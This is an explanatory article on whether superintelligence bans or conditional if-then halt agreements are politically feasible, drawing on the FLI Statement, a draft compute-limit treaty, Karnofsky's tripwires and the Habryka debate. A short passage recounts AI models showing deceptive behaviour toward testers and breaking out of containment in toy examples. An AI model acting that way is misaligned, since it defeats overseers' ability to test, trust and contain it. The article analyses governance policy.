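# Political feasibility of superintelligence bans and conditional if-then halt agreements

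## What are a superintelligence ban and a conditional halt agreement?

A superintelligence ban and a conditional halt agreement are two proposed ways to stop the most dangerous AI development. Under a ban, governments forbid the development of superintelligence now and lift the ban only when stated conditions hold. Under a conditional halt agreement, development continues, but participating companies or states must stop training or deploying a model once it reaches an ability they named in advance. Both proposals would mainly affect frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability then available, and the governments with power over them, especially those of the United States and China.

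Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks. The White House now uses "Super Intelligence" much more broadly. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order applies to websites, reports, correspondence and other non-statutory documents, and for now it uses the existing legal definition of AI. The term therefore covers every system that federal law already counted as AI, however limited.

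The new name has also been applied to earlier programs and policies. A school competition called the Presidential AI Challenge in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) is now the Presidential SI Challenge on the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, where a July 2025 executive order on technology exports is labelled "The American SI Stack". The site's slogan about a "race for Super Intelligence" also refers to AI in general. Spelling does not reliably show which meaning a writer intends. The president's term is two words on the website but one word in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Giella also reports that some agencies still write "AI".

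### The ban

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, launched in October 2025 with signatures from scientists, religious leaders and political figures on the left and right. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces its full text, which is one sentence. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably". The prohibition would therefore stand if every AI researcher agreed that a design was safe but the public still objected.

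The sentence sets no limit on any particular activity and names nobody to judge whether consensus or buy-in exists, so it is easy to sign and nobody could yet be in breach of it. Turning it into rules takes much more text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and regard a halt as the only acceptable answer to the risk that humans lose control of AI.

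Nobody knows how much training produces a superintelligence. The draft agreement limits computation as a substitute for limiting what models can do, because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, added up over a whole training run. The draft forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a government must report the code, the data and the expected computation beforehand, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. Below 10²², anyone may train freely. Existing models may stay in use, but nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

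Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the paper's estimate, such a cluster reaches 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years, which is one reason the proposed agreement allows no larger cluster outside monitored facilities. The upper limit would require developers to train at a smaller scale than they had already reached. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by the paper's count, between 50 and 100 models were above the limit by mid-2025.

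A limit on computation would become less effective over time if research continued as before. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model with the same ability as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be trained within the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. The draft therefore restricts research as well, and this is its most contentious part. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that a halt cannot work without it.

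States would join in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and moving to the full agreement as political will grows. Once the full agreement was in force, they would have 120 days to move all larger chip clusters into declared facilities. The halt could last for decades. The authors think five years might cut the risk substantially but still be too short. Their suggested conditions for lifting the halt include a years-long record of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), a settled consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development.

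The draft acknowledges that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections might expose secrets. It also concedes that the political will does not exist. It is best read as a specification of what its authors think would be enough, and therefore as a demanding version of what a ban would require of governments.

### The conditional halt

The conditional structure began with companies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop it in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". A developer that makes an if-then commitment promises to follow this rule, and to delay deployment or further development if the safeguards are not ready. The capability that triggers the commitment is called a capability threshold, or,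 in Karnofsky's term, a tripwire. Companies usually publish their thresholds, their safeguards and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold in a document called a safety framework. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a fairly detailed one, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write something similar.

In one of Karnofsky's examples, an AI model crosses the threshold if its advice, as good as a human expert's, would give a person without deep expertise a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The person is assumed to have a college education and a moderate amount of time and money. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that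 make up the trained system, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both must not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing further development when warning signs appear.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists six candidate thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and one concerns mass persuasion. The sixth, the automation of AI research, is closest to superintelligence. A model reaches it if it can do all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company for a similar total cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, by any route, compared with 2022–2024.

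The concern behind this threshold is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Karnofsky put the top research teams of 2024 at no more than a few hundred people each, and estimated that a model able to replace them could amount to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late 2026 that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues want development to halt before any system can automate AI research, whereas Karnofsky would let developers approach that point and have strong safeguards ready when they reach it.

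His position calls for some caution. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He recommends if-then commitments partly because they avoid slowing technology unnecessarily. He presents the thresholds as a sketch and does not address enforcement, transparency or accountability.

Those omissions matter because one company's if-then commitment is not yet a conditional halt agreement. Such an agreement requires several companies or states to share a commitment to stop if the condition is met. The early frameworks were looser. Under Google DeepMind's, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, the company would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols" if a model reached a threshold too soon. Under OpenAI's, the company could not sell a model rated "high" for danger but could keep developing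 it; only a "critical" rating barred further development. Pacing, which several company leaders favoured in late 2026, requires less than either structure because developers slow the growth of capabilities without stopping it.

### Where the two structures differ

| | Ban | Conditional halt agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule forbids today | Developing superintelligence; in the draft by Scher and colleagues, also large training runs and some research | Nothing, until a model reaches a threshold |
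| Who carries the burden of proof | Those who want to build | Those who want a halt; past the threshold, the developer, who must show that the safeguards work |
| What evidence changes the rule | Scientific consensus on safety, together with public support | Test results that show a dangerous ability, or one close to it |
| Who decides | Nobody named in the Statement; in the draft, the United States and China, each with a veto | The company itself under a voluntary framework; a regulator or joint body under a law or treaty |
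| How the rule ends | Governments lift it when the conditions hold, perhaps after decades | It needs no end; each halt lasts until the safeguards are ready |

The ban is itself conditional. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, wrote in a comment that Hardin reproduces, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the scientific condition, but public buy-in is not a safety measure, and the sentence Russell signed does contain the word "prohibition". Still, he is right that this is not a ban in the usual sense, because it prohibits development unless certain conditions are met. A conditional halt instead allows development until a specified condition triggers a stop.

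The reversed default matters most when evidence is missing. Under either structure, a developer has to stop if tests plainly show that its model is dangerous and no safeguard works, and may proceed if scientists and the public are both satisfied that the system is safe. When nobody has shown danger or safety, work stops under a ban and continues under a conditional agreement.

That middle region is wide because tests of AI models can mislead in both directions. A model may fail a test but show the ability when someone rewords the request or trains it a little further, or it may pass only because it memorised similar tasks. Scher and colleagues base much of their case against waiting on this uncertainty. They argue that developers might overshoot a dangerous threshold without noticing, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police its use as well as its training. While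 governments wait, chips also spread and become harder to trace.

Because tests are unreliable, Karnofsky proposes leaving a margin. Developers can treat a threshold as crossed when a model comes near it. They can also prepare what he calls limit evals, the hardest tests anyone could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Karnofsky suggests that if a model passes, developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability and act accordingly. A wider margin makes a conditional agreement more like a ban. The draft treaty also has an if-then clause, which lets its technical body pause an approved training run if monitoring finds worrying abilities.

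The same voting rule also has different effects under the two defaults. In the draft treaty, the governing council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. The head of the technical body may change a limit alone in an urgent case, but only for thirty days. Either country can therefore block a lasting increase in the training limits. In a conditional agreement with the same rule, either country could prevent the halt from starting by refusing to accept that a model had crossed the threshold.

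### What counts as acceptance

A proposal is politically feasible to the extent that the people and governments whose consent it needs are likely to give it. There are four levels of consent, each more demanding than the last: endorsing a statement, making a voluntary pledge, enacting a law and ratifying a treaty. Endorsing a statement takes little more than a signature. A company that breaks a pledge risks its reputation, and one that breaks a law risks penalties. However, legislators can repeal laws, and in the United States a national law or order can override state laws on the same subject (federal pre-emption). A treaty like the draft would bring foreign inspectors into a country's data centres. By late 2025, tens of thousands of people had endorsed the Statement, while the leading developers had adopted if-then commitments as pledges, a difference in level of consent that a count of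 supporters would not show.

Signing an agreement is also different from complying with it. A conditional pledge may require little for years, because the obligation to stop applies only when a model nears the threshold, whereas a ban would require compliance from the first day. Even treaty membership does not reliably show who complies. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, but North Korea acquired nuclear weapons after signing it. Taiwan is not a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

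## Why might a promise to stop later be easier to accept than a ban now?

From the first day of a ban, a company would have to cancel training runs, leave chips idle and explain the losses to investors. A conditional halt puts most of this off until a model nears the threshold.

Conditional agreements may win more support than an immediate ban because they delay any halt. A halt three years away matters less to people than one today, particularly to executives and politicians who may have left their jobs by then. It may also never happen, because the models may not reach the threshold or the safeguards may be ready when they do. People who doubt that AI will become dangerous think this likely, so they expect to give up very little. Finally, at the time of signing, nobody knows for certain which company's model will cross the threshold first.

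Karnofsky's argument relies mostly on people who doubt that dangerous AI capabilities will arrive soon. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he calls an if-then commitment a potentially "appealing compromise" between people who expect a dangerous capability soon and people who expect it much later or never. The first group expects important safeguards before long, while the doubters expect to do little more than run tests. In 2023 he had already written that he saw the possibility of "a much broader consensus around conditional pausing" than around an immediate pause. Readers quoted that line back to him in the LessWrong discussion of his February 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

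Each of the two camps accepts the deal because it thinks the other is wrong about the facts. This allows a wide coalition to sign, but many of its members have agreed to a halt only because they do not believe it will happen.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a one-year halt today would cost a developer 100, in any unit of money. The developer instead promises to halt for a year if its model crosses a threshold in three years' time, and it puts the chance of that at 40%. It discounts future costs at 15% a year, so each year of delay multiplies a cost by 0.85. The expected cost of the promise is then:

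0.40 × 0.85³ × 100 ≈ 25

The promise costs a quarter as much as stopping now, but a growing company has more to lose from a later halt. If revenue triples in the meantime, the halt will cost 300, and the expected cost at signing rises to about 74, which is still less than the 100 it would cost to stop now. However, on the day the model crosses the threshold, the discount and the 60% chance of paying nothing are gone, and the developer is certain to face the full cost of 300.

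The result depends heavily on what the signatory believes:

| Signatory's estimate of the chance of crossing the threshold | Expected cost if revenue stays flat | Expected cost if revenue triples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 9 |
| 40% | 25 | 74 |
| 90% | 55 | 166 |

If revenue triples, the promise costs more than an immediate halt once the signatory puts the chance above about 54%. The deferred-cost argument is therefore strongest for companies that doubt the danger or expect slow growth. On these numbers, a developer that forecasts booming revenue and dangerous models within three years should prefer to stop now. If it still prefers the promise, it probably expects to have the safeguards ready or doesn't expect to keep its word.

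The example favors the ban in one respect because it assumes both halts last equally long. A ban could last for decades, though a conditional halt could also last more than a year. The example doesn't count the benefits of stopping either, including any catastrophe avoided.

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) used the same kind of arithmetic in an earlier proposal, that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. In the paper's example, a signatory earns $5 trillion in 2060. Discounted at 10% a year, its donation has a present cost of $64.9 billion. If the company has a 1% chance of such profits, the expected cost falls to about $649 million, some 60% more than leading corporate philanthropy at the time. A large technology company could afford that today. The one company that made the profits would owe the full, undiscounted donation.

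### Not knowing who will have to stop

The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in the resulting society. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, treats this as a special case of a broader type of rule, which restrains self-interest by leaving decision-makers uncertain about who will benefit from a decision and who will bear its burdens. A capability threshold could work this way, because a company that cannot tell whether the rule will stop its own model or a reckless competitor's has a reason to want fair terms.

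Research on environmental treaties gives this idea some support. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) starts from a 1998 model by Na and Shin in which uncertainty could help countries form agreements that hold without outside enforcement. Later models also suggested that learning more can make cooperation harder. The paper re-examines this result because governments were putting so much effort into reducing uncertainty about climate change. If the finding carries over to AI, it creates a problem for conditional agreements, because the tests that show whether a developer has crossed a threshold also show how close it is. Signatories would then do best to settle the terms before the tests become good.

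Uncertainty can also discourage agreement. In *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, Urpelainen (2012) uses a game-theoretic model of states that worry about weakening their outside options, meaning what they could obtain if cooperation failed. In the model, uncertainty about this effect is an obstacle to deep cooperation. A developer that halts has a similar worry, because it may lose staff, customers and its technical lead, and it cannot know how much bargaining power it will have left when the parties next negotiate. The two findings are compatible because they concern different unknowns. A company can be more willing to sign because it doesn't know who will bear the burden, yet still hold back because it doesn't know how much that burden would weaken it.

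One model built for AI companies contradicts the veil argument more directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) compares firms that sign before they know their capabilities with firms that sign when everyone's capabilities are known. In the model, firms are more likely to join when capabilities are known, so those that sign early have little reason to back out later. If that held for halts, early signing would be unnecessary and the fear of later defection exaggerated. But the result may well not transfer, because a windfall clause lets the winner build its system and then share the profits, whereas a halt prevents the winner from building it.

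In practice, there is little uncertainty about who would have to stop first under a conditional agreement. Few companies train frontier models, and the leader can guess that it will probably reach a threshold before the others. Leading and trailing states are in a similar position.

### The temptation to break the promise

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to announce in advance but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. Conditional halts are prone to this because the signatory gets many of the benefits early, including good publicity, its rivals' matching promises and perhaps lighter regulation. By the time its model crosses the threshold, it has already enjoyed much of this but still faces the cost of 300. An insurer is in a similar position after a fire, when it has collected the premiums and owes the claim, but courts can make it pay, whereas nobody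 has comparable power over a company that breaks a purely voluntary pledge.

Crossing a threshold also provides new evidence suggesting that the danger is real, and a developer convinced by it might stop even without having promised to. The promise matters most when the developer is still unconvinced, which is also when it has the strongest reason to break the promise.

Climate policy has struggled with commitment problems for decades. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2009), in *Implementing Long-Term Climate Policy*, describe three: time inconsistency, domestic politics and international anarchy, which is the lack of any authority above states. Each is hard to solve alone, and they think facing all three at once is a major reason climate policy has made only modest progress. A conditional halt between states would face the same combination, since a government might change its mind, its successor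 might disown the deal, and no higher authority could enforce it. Sprinz and Tørstad (2026) reviewed the later research in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* and found that time inconsistency and credible commitment were still problems.

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* provides some first-hand evidence from an AI company. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and describes preparing for the policy's next thresholds, which concerned weapons and the automation of AI research. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of them, the policy would have required the company to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky thought this could be extremely damaging to the company and bring little visible public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare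 that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track.

He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. His account is one insider's recollection, and he offers it to defend a change he led, in which Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause alone. (GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow.) Still, the worked example would predict the pressure he reports. That pressure also suggests that a developer is likely to defect by concluding that its model has not crossed the threshold, rather than by openly breaking its promise.

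Signatories can also write an exit into the agreement. Karnofsky's 2024 primer suggests an escape clause that would release a developer if a competitor outside the arrangement came close to building more capable models. In the worked example, the clause would cut the expected cost from 74 to 37 for a developer that sees an even chance of this happening. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that treaties of this kind also generally include an option to terminate. Drafters could leave it out. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country normally cannot withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it.

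Closing these exits makes the promise more credible but raises the expected cost of signing. A company that can leave freely may count that cost as almost nothing, which is much of the reason a conditional halt is easy to accept. A company that expects others to hold it to its word has to count the full 74, or 166 if it thinks the threshold is close.

### Can a capability test bind anyone?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that conditional commitments can work as policy. In his reply to Karnofsky's post, he argued that nobody had worked out how to connect a capability test to a policy process. Such a law would have to define the capability, choose the test, appoint someone to judge the result and give someone the power to order a halt. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), an academic review that recommends a conditional treaty, acknowledges that a threshold based on a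 model's expected abilities may be hard to enforce.

Habryka thought limits on computation were the only thresholds with much chance of becoming law. Karnofsky answered that he had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs, only in making developers report large ones.

Another participant in the same discussion offered Measure 4.2 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a counterexample. Under this measure, a company will proceed with a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable", which is recognisably an if-then rule. However, the commenter adds that companies determine this with the methods of their own safety frameworks, so the pressure Karnofsky describes would apply here too. Karnofsky himself thinks no regulation has come close to requiring a pause under set conditions.

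This dispute is empirical. One clear case in which a test result stopped a model against its developer's wishes would be strong evidence against Habryka's view, while years of test results that changed nothing would support it.

### Do thresholds stay where people put them?

Even a workable test is of little use if developers revise the threshold as they approach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong essay, illustrates this by imagining a commitment written in 2020 for developers to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or displayed some ability to act as an agent. AI models have since done all of these things or come close. The essay argues that companies should therefore act as if they had signed the commitment, and pause until safety researchers at least agree on the right safeguards and those safeguards are fully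 in place.

The essay's obvious weakness is that its author chose the triggers after seeing what the models did. A list actually written in 2020 might have included events that still have not happened, or demanded something milder than a pause. People also have good reasons to change their minds. A weak model that deceives its testers in an experiment is a worrying sign but does little harm by itself, so someone could fairly conclude that the 2020 trigger was too sensitive. But a developer with 300 at stake would be inclined to reach this conclusion whether or not it was correct.

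Real safety frameworks are dated, so outsiders can compare successive versions and check whether a company learned something about the risk before it relaxed a threshold, or relaxed it merely because it had become hard to meet. With an imaginary commitment, there is no way to distinguish learning from rationalisation.

Karnofsky argues that thresholds are also hard to hold in place because a company can enter a "grey zone", where it can no longer make a good case that a risk is low but cannot show convincingly that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, stronger safeguards that include measures to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort and a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence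 that the risk was high. In the worked example, everyone recognises the day the halt falls due. If Anthropic's experience is typical, the parties will instead face many months of arguable evidence, with no clear day on which to halt.

### Was a pause easier to win in 2023?

If a halt becomes more expensive as the industry grows, it is cheapest early. In the worked example, the developer that would lose 100 today would lose 300 three years later, and would have three times the revenue to use against the rule. Treaties also take years to negotiate. A serious objection to the conditional approach is therefore that its supporters miss the best opportunity for a ban by waiting for a threshold.

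Karnofsky and Habryka came close to debating this in 2026. Karnofsky suggested that Habryka might believe a pause was politically achievable in 2023 but had since become harder to win. Karnofsky strongly disagreed, because he thought political will for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes, and that this counted even more against campaigns for an immediate pause than against conditional commitments.

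Habryka rejected the view that Karnofsky had attributed to him, saying that a sudden pause in 2023 had never seemed feasible to him. He objected that safety advocates had put their effort into conditional commitments instead of pressing for rules that would slow development immediately, such as legal liability for harm, licensing and moratoriums on data centres. He also wanted them to talk to policymakers directly about the risk of extinction. Karnofsky replied that testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards had changed how companies behave, and that he had seen little progress from any attempt to slow AI down. The two disagree about whether conditional commitments took effort away from something better, but neither claims that a full pause was feasible in 2023.

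Karnofsky also argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been a mistake even if governments had agreed to it. He thought it would have barely reduced catastrophic risk and would have deprived researchers of many opportunities to do useful alignment work and learn about AI risk more broadly. Habryka partly agrees. He does not think a short pause in the past few years would have been useful by itself, and he would have preferred to stop at roughly the capabilities he expects in early 2027. He would have supported an earlier pause mainly because it would have made later ones more likely. Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), thought a pause would be much more feasible once good safety standards existed and there was significant evidence of hazardous capabilities, but he did not know whether it would be feasible even then.

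In one case modeled in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the pause that reduces risk most begins after 9.2 months. If the pause must also keep risk below a set ceiling and end before the developer loses its lead, the best start moves to 13.5 months. The best start also varies with how much protection each month of safety research provides. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a mutual pause during which computing power keeps growing, which is a reason not to stop too early. In its main example, a country has 12 months to respond to a rival's secret advance when the pause begins, but only 5.74 months two years later.

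Researchers could check some of this. They could count how many of the important safety findings made since 2023 needed models more capable than that year's. A high share would support Karnofsky's claim that an early pause would have achieved little. Political scientists could track whether opposition to AI limits hardens as the companies' revenues grow. It is much harder to establish what governments would have accepted in 2023 under a different campaign, because that campaign never took place. Who should bear the risk while the evidence remains unclear is partly a question of values, so people who agree on the facts could still disagree about it.

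## Who has called for a ban, and how have AI companies answered?

The first widely signed call for AI companies to stop came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk, and Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the image-model company Stability AI, according to The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*.

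The labs kept accelerating instead of pausing, and they spent heavily on computing infrastructure. Musk himself now leads a frontier developer, xAI. The request was voluntary, and a lab that obeyed it alone would have lost ground to the others. It would also have affected the labs unequally, because OpenAI had already reached the proposed limit and would have had to stop at once, while its rivals could have kept training until they caught up.

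The letter may also have made later appeals harder. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi writes that he declined to sign the letter but was glad it existed, and now thinks he was wrong to be glad. He says critics have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if everyone who gives such warnings had wanted a pause in 2023.

Company leaders were much more willing to sign a one-sentence statement that did not commit them to any action. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Supporters of a ban have quoted that admission back to them ever since.

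### The 2025 Statement

The Future of Life Institute tried again with the Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg Law covered on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The new text had no six-month limit and did not mention any existing model. It attracted people who seldom sign anything together. The scientists included Bengio, Russell, and Nobel laureates such as Geoffrey Hinton. Hardin also lists Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. The religious signatories included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. Moore was one of President Trump's earliest supporters, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.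 The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed.

Zvi counted 32,214 signatures on the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* soon after its launch. The statement's website now shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a matching petition by Ekō, another campaign group.

Far fewer signatories come from the companies the Statement was meant to restrain. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* described it as aimed squarely at Google, OpenAI and Meta, and Fortune (2025) reported that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were actively pursuing superintelligence when it appeared. The organisers promoted two business figures, Wozniak and Richard Branson, neither of whom runs a frontier developer. The announcement did not name Altman, Amodei or Hassabis, who had all signed the earlier sentence about extinction.

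No frontier developer appears to have published a formal reply to the Statement. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders pressed for an answer, writing to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to tell them to "stand by your words" and pause AI development. According to *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026), all three have publicly committed to stop or slow down if their systems become too risky to control safely. Sanders was therefore using if-then commitments to demand an immediate halt. His demand follows from those commitments only if their condition has already been met, and under a voluntary framework the company decides whether it has.

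By September, Amodei, Altman and Musk were asking for more government oversight (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press), but those requests did not amount to accepting a ban.

### How good are the objections?

The companies have said little about the Statement, so other people have made most of the public case against it. Zvi reproduces a long exchange between the Statement's defenders and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism. AI companies could make the same arguments, but neither man spoke for a developer, and the companies may not agree with them.

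Ball first objected that a ban is easy to endorse only while its details are left unspecified. Any workable version, he thought, "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global body with essentially unchecked power. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can agree on a goal first and work out specific plans later. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, argued that campaigners were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

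Ball is right about the burdens of a ban, since the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes inspections and limits on research. But it would not create an unchecked world authority, because the United States and China would each have a veto. Tegmark's analogy gives no reason to think the two governments would ever sign the treaty.

The objection about rivals has much more support inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They argued that competition keeps any single lab from slowing down on its own. In Washington, the same worry is about China. According to Cappelletti, a central argument against sweeping restrictions is that China might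 continue while the United States slows.

Advocates have two replies. Sanders told Cappelletti that the two countries can avoid the most dangerous AI only by cooperating, and compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, argues in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, so it would endanger the country that built it as much as everyone else.

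The worry about rivals is a strong reason not to stop alone but a poor reason to oppose a ban that binds everyone, and the employees themselves concluded that governments should coordinate. Sobel's reply holds only for governments that share his view of the danger, which would have no incentive to cheat. A government that expects to control the system would still want to build it, and may suspect its rival of thinking the same. The nuclear comparison is also weaker than Sanders suggests, because Reagan and Gorbachev were limiting missiles that both sides already had and could count.

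Another objection is that a ban might sacrifice some of AI's benefits. Krishnan called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter, but its supporters say it would leave useful AI alone. Hardin quotes several of them, including Moore and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who want controllable tools for curing diseases and solving other practical problems, and think this doesn't require superintelligence. Zvi adds that Krishnan does not expect even human-level AI soon, and argues that if Krishnan is right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect development for years.

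Zvi's argument works against Krishnan if the ban covers only systems that might plausibly become superintelligent, but not if governments need a wide safety margin to enforce it. Scher and colleagues proposed a limit on training compute that dozens of models had already exceeded in 2025, so their version would immediately stop developers from training new general-purpose models. Nobody knows how many of the hoped-for medical and scientific advances depend on such models and how many could come from narrower tools.

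Ball's most interesting objection is that he could not see how existing safety research would proceed under the Statement's clause about waiting for proof of safety. He claimed that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply said never to build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised by this because he had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball. Another defender maintained that developers can prove a system safe before building it. Zvi, also a signatory, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

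This disagreement among supporters matters because a strict ban would prevent the work needed to resolve it if scientists can reach a consensus only by experimenting on systems close to superintelligence. Karnofsky made a milder version of this argument against a pause in 2023. The draft treaty partly answers it by leaving existing models in use, so researchers could keep studying them. Advocates can also cite Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Sobel quotes him as saying that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. Irving's former job suggests that he understands what safety research needs, but his opinion doesn't settle how much researchers can learn from weaker models.

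The final objection is that legislators cannot ban what they cannot define, and campaigners do define superintelligence differently. The note accompanying the Statement refers to AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin wrote "most" in the press release. In *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign group ControlAI uses the term for AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The bill Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

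Tegmark's child-labour analogy is a fair defence of signing a statement before the definitions exist, but not of passing a vague criminal law. Some violations of the Sanders and Casar bill could bring up to 20 years in prison. The difficulty is not limited to bans, since Habryka raised much the same doubt about writing capability thresholds into law. A limit on computation is much easier to define, but it also applies to models that are nowhere near superintelligence.

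Advocates often respond by pointing to company leaders' own admissions. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the Statement, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that the chief executives have repeatedly conceded the danger of extinction but now "prefer to cloud the issue" because they want to escape regulation. These admissions undercut any company that now calls the danger imaginary, but they don't show that a company must support a ban. An executive can consistently believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and that a careful developer should reach it before a careless one. That position depends on somebody building it anyway, so a ban that really stopped everyone would remove this reason for continuing.

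### Employees who want a ban

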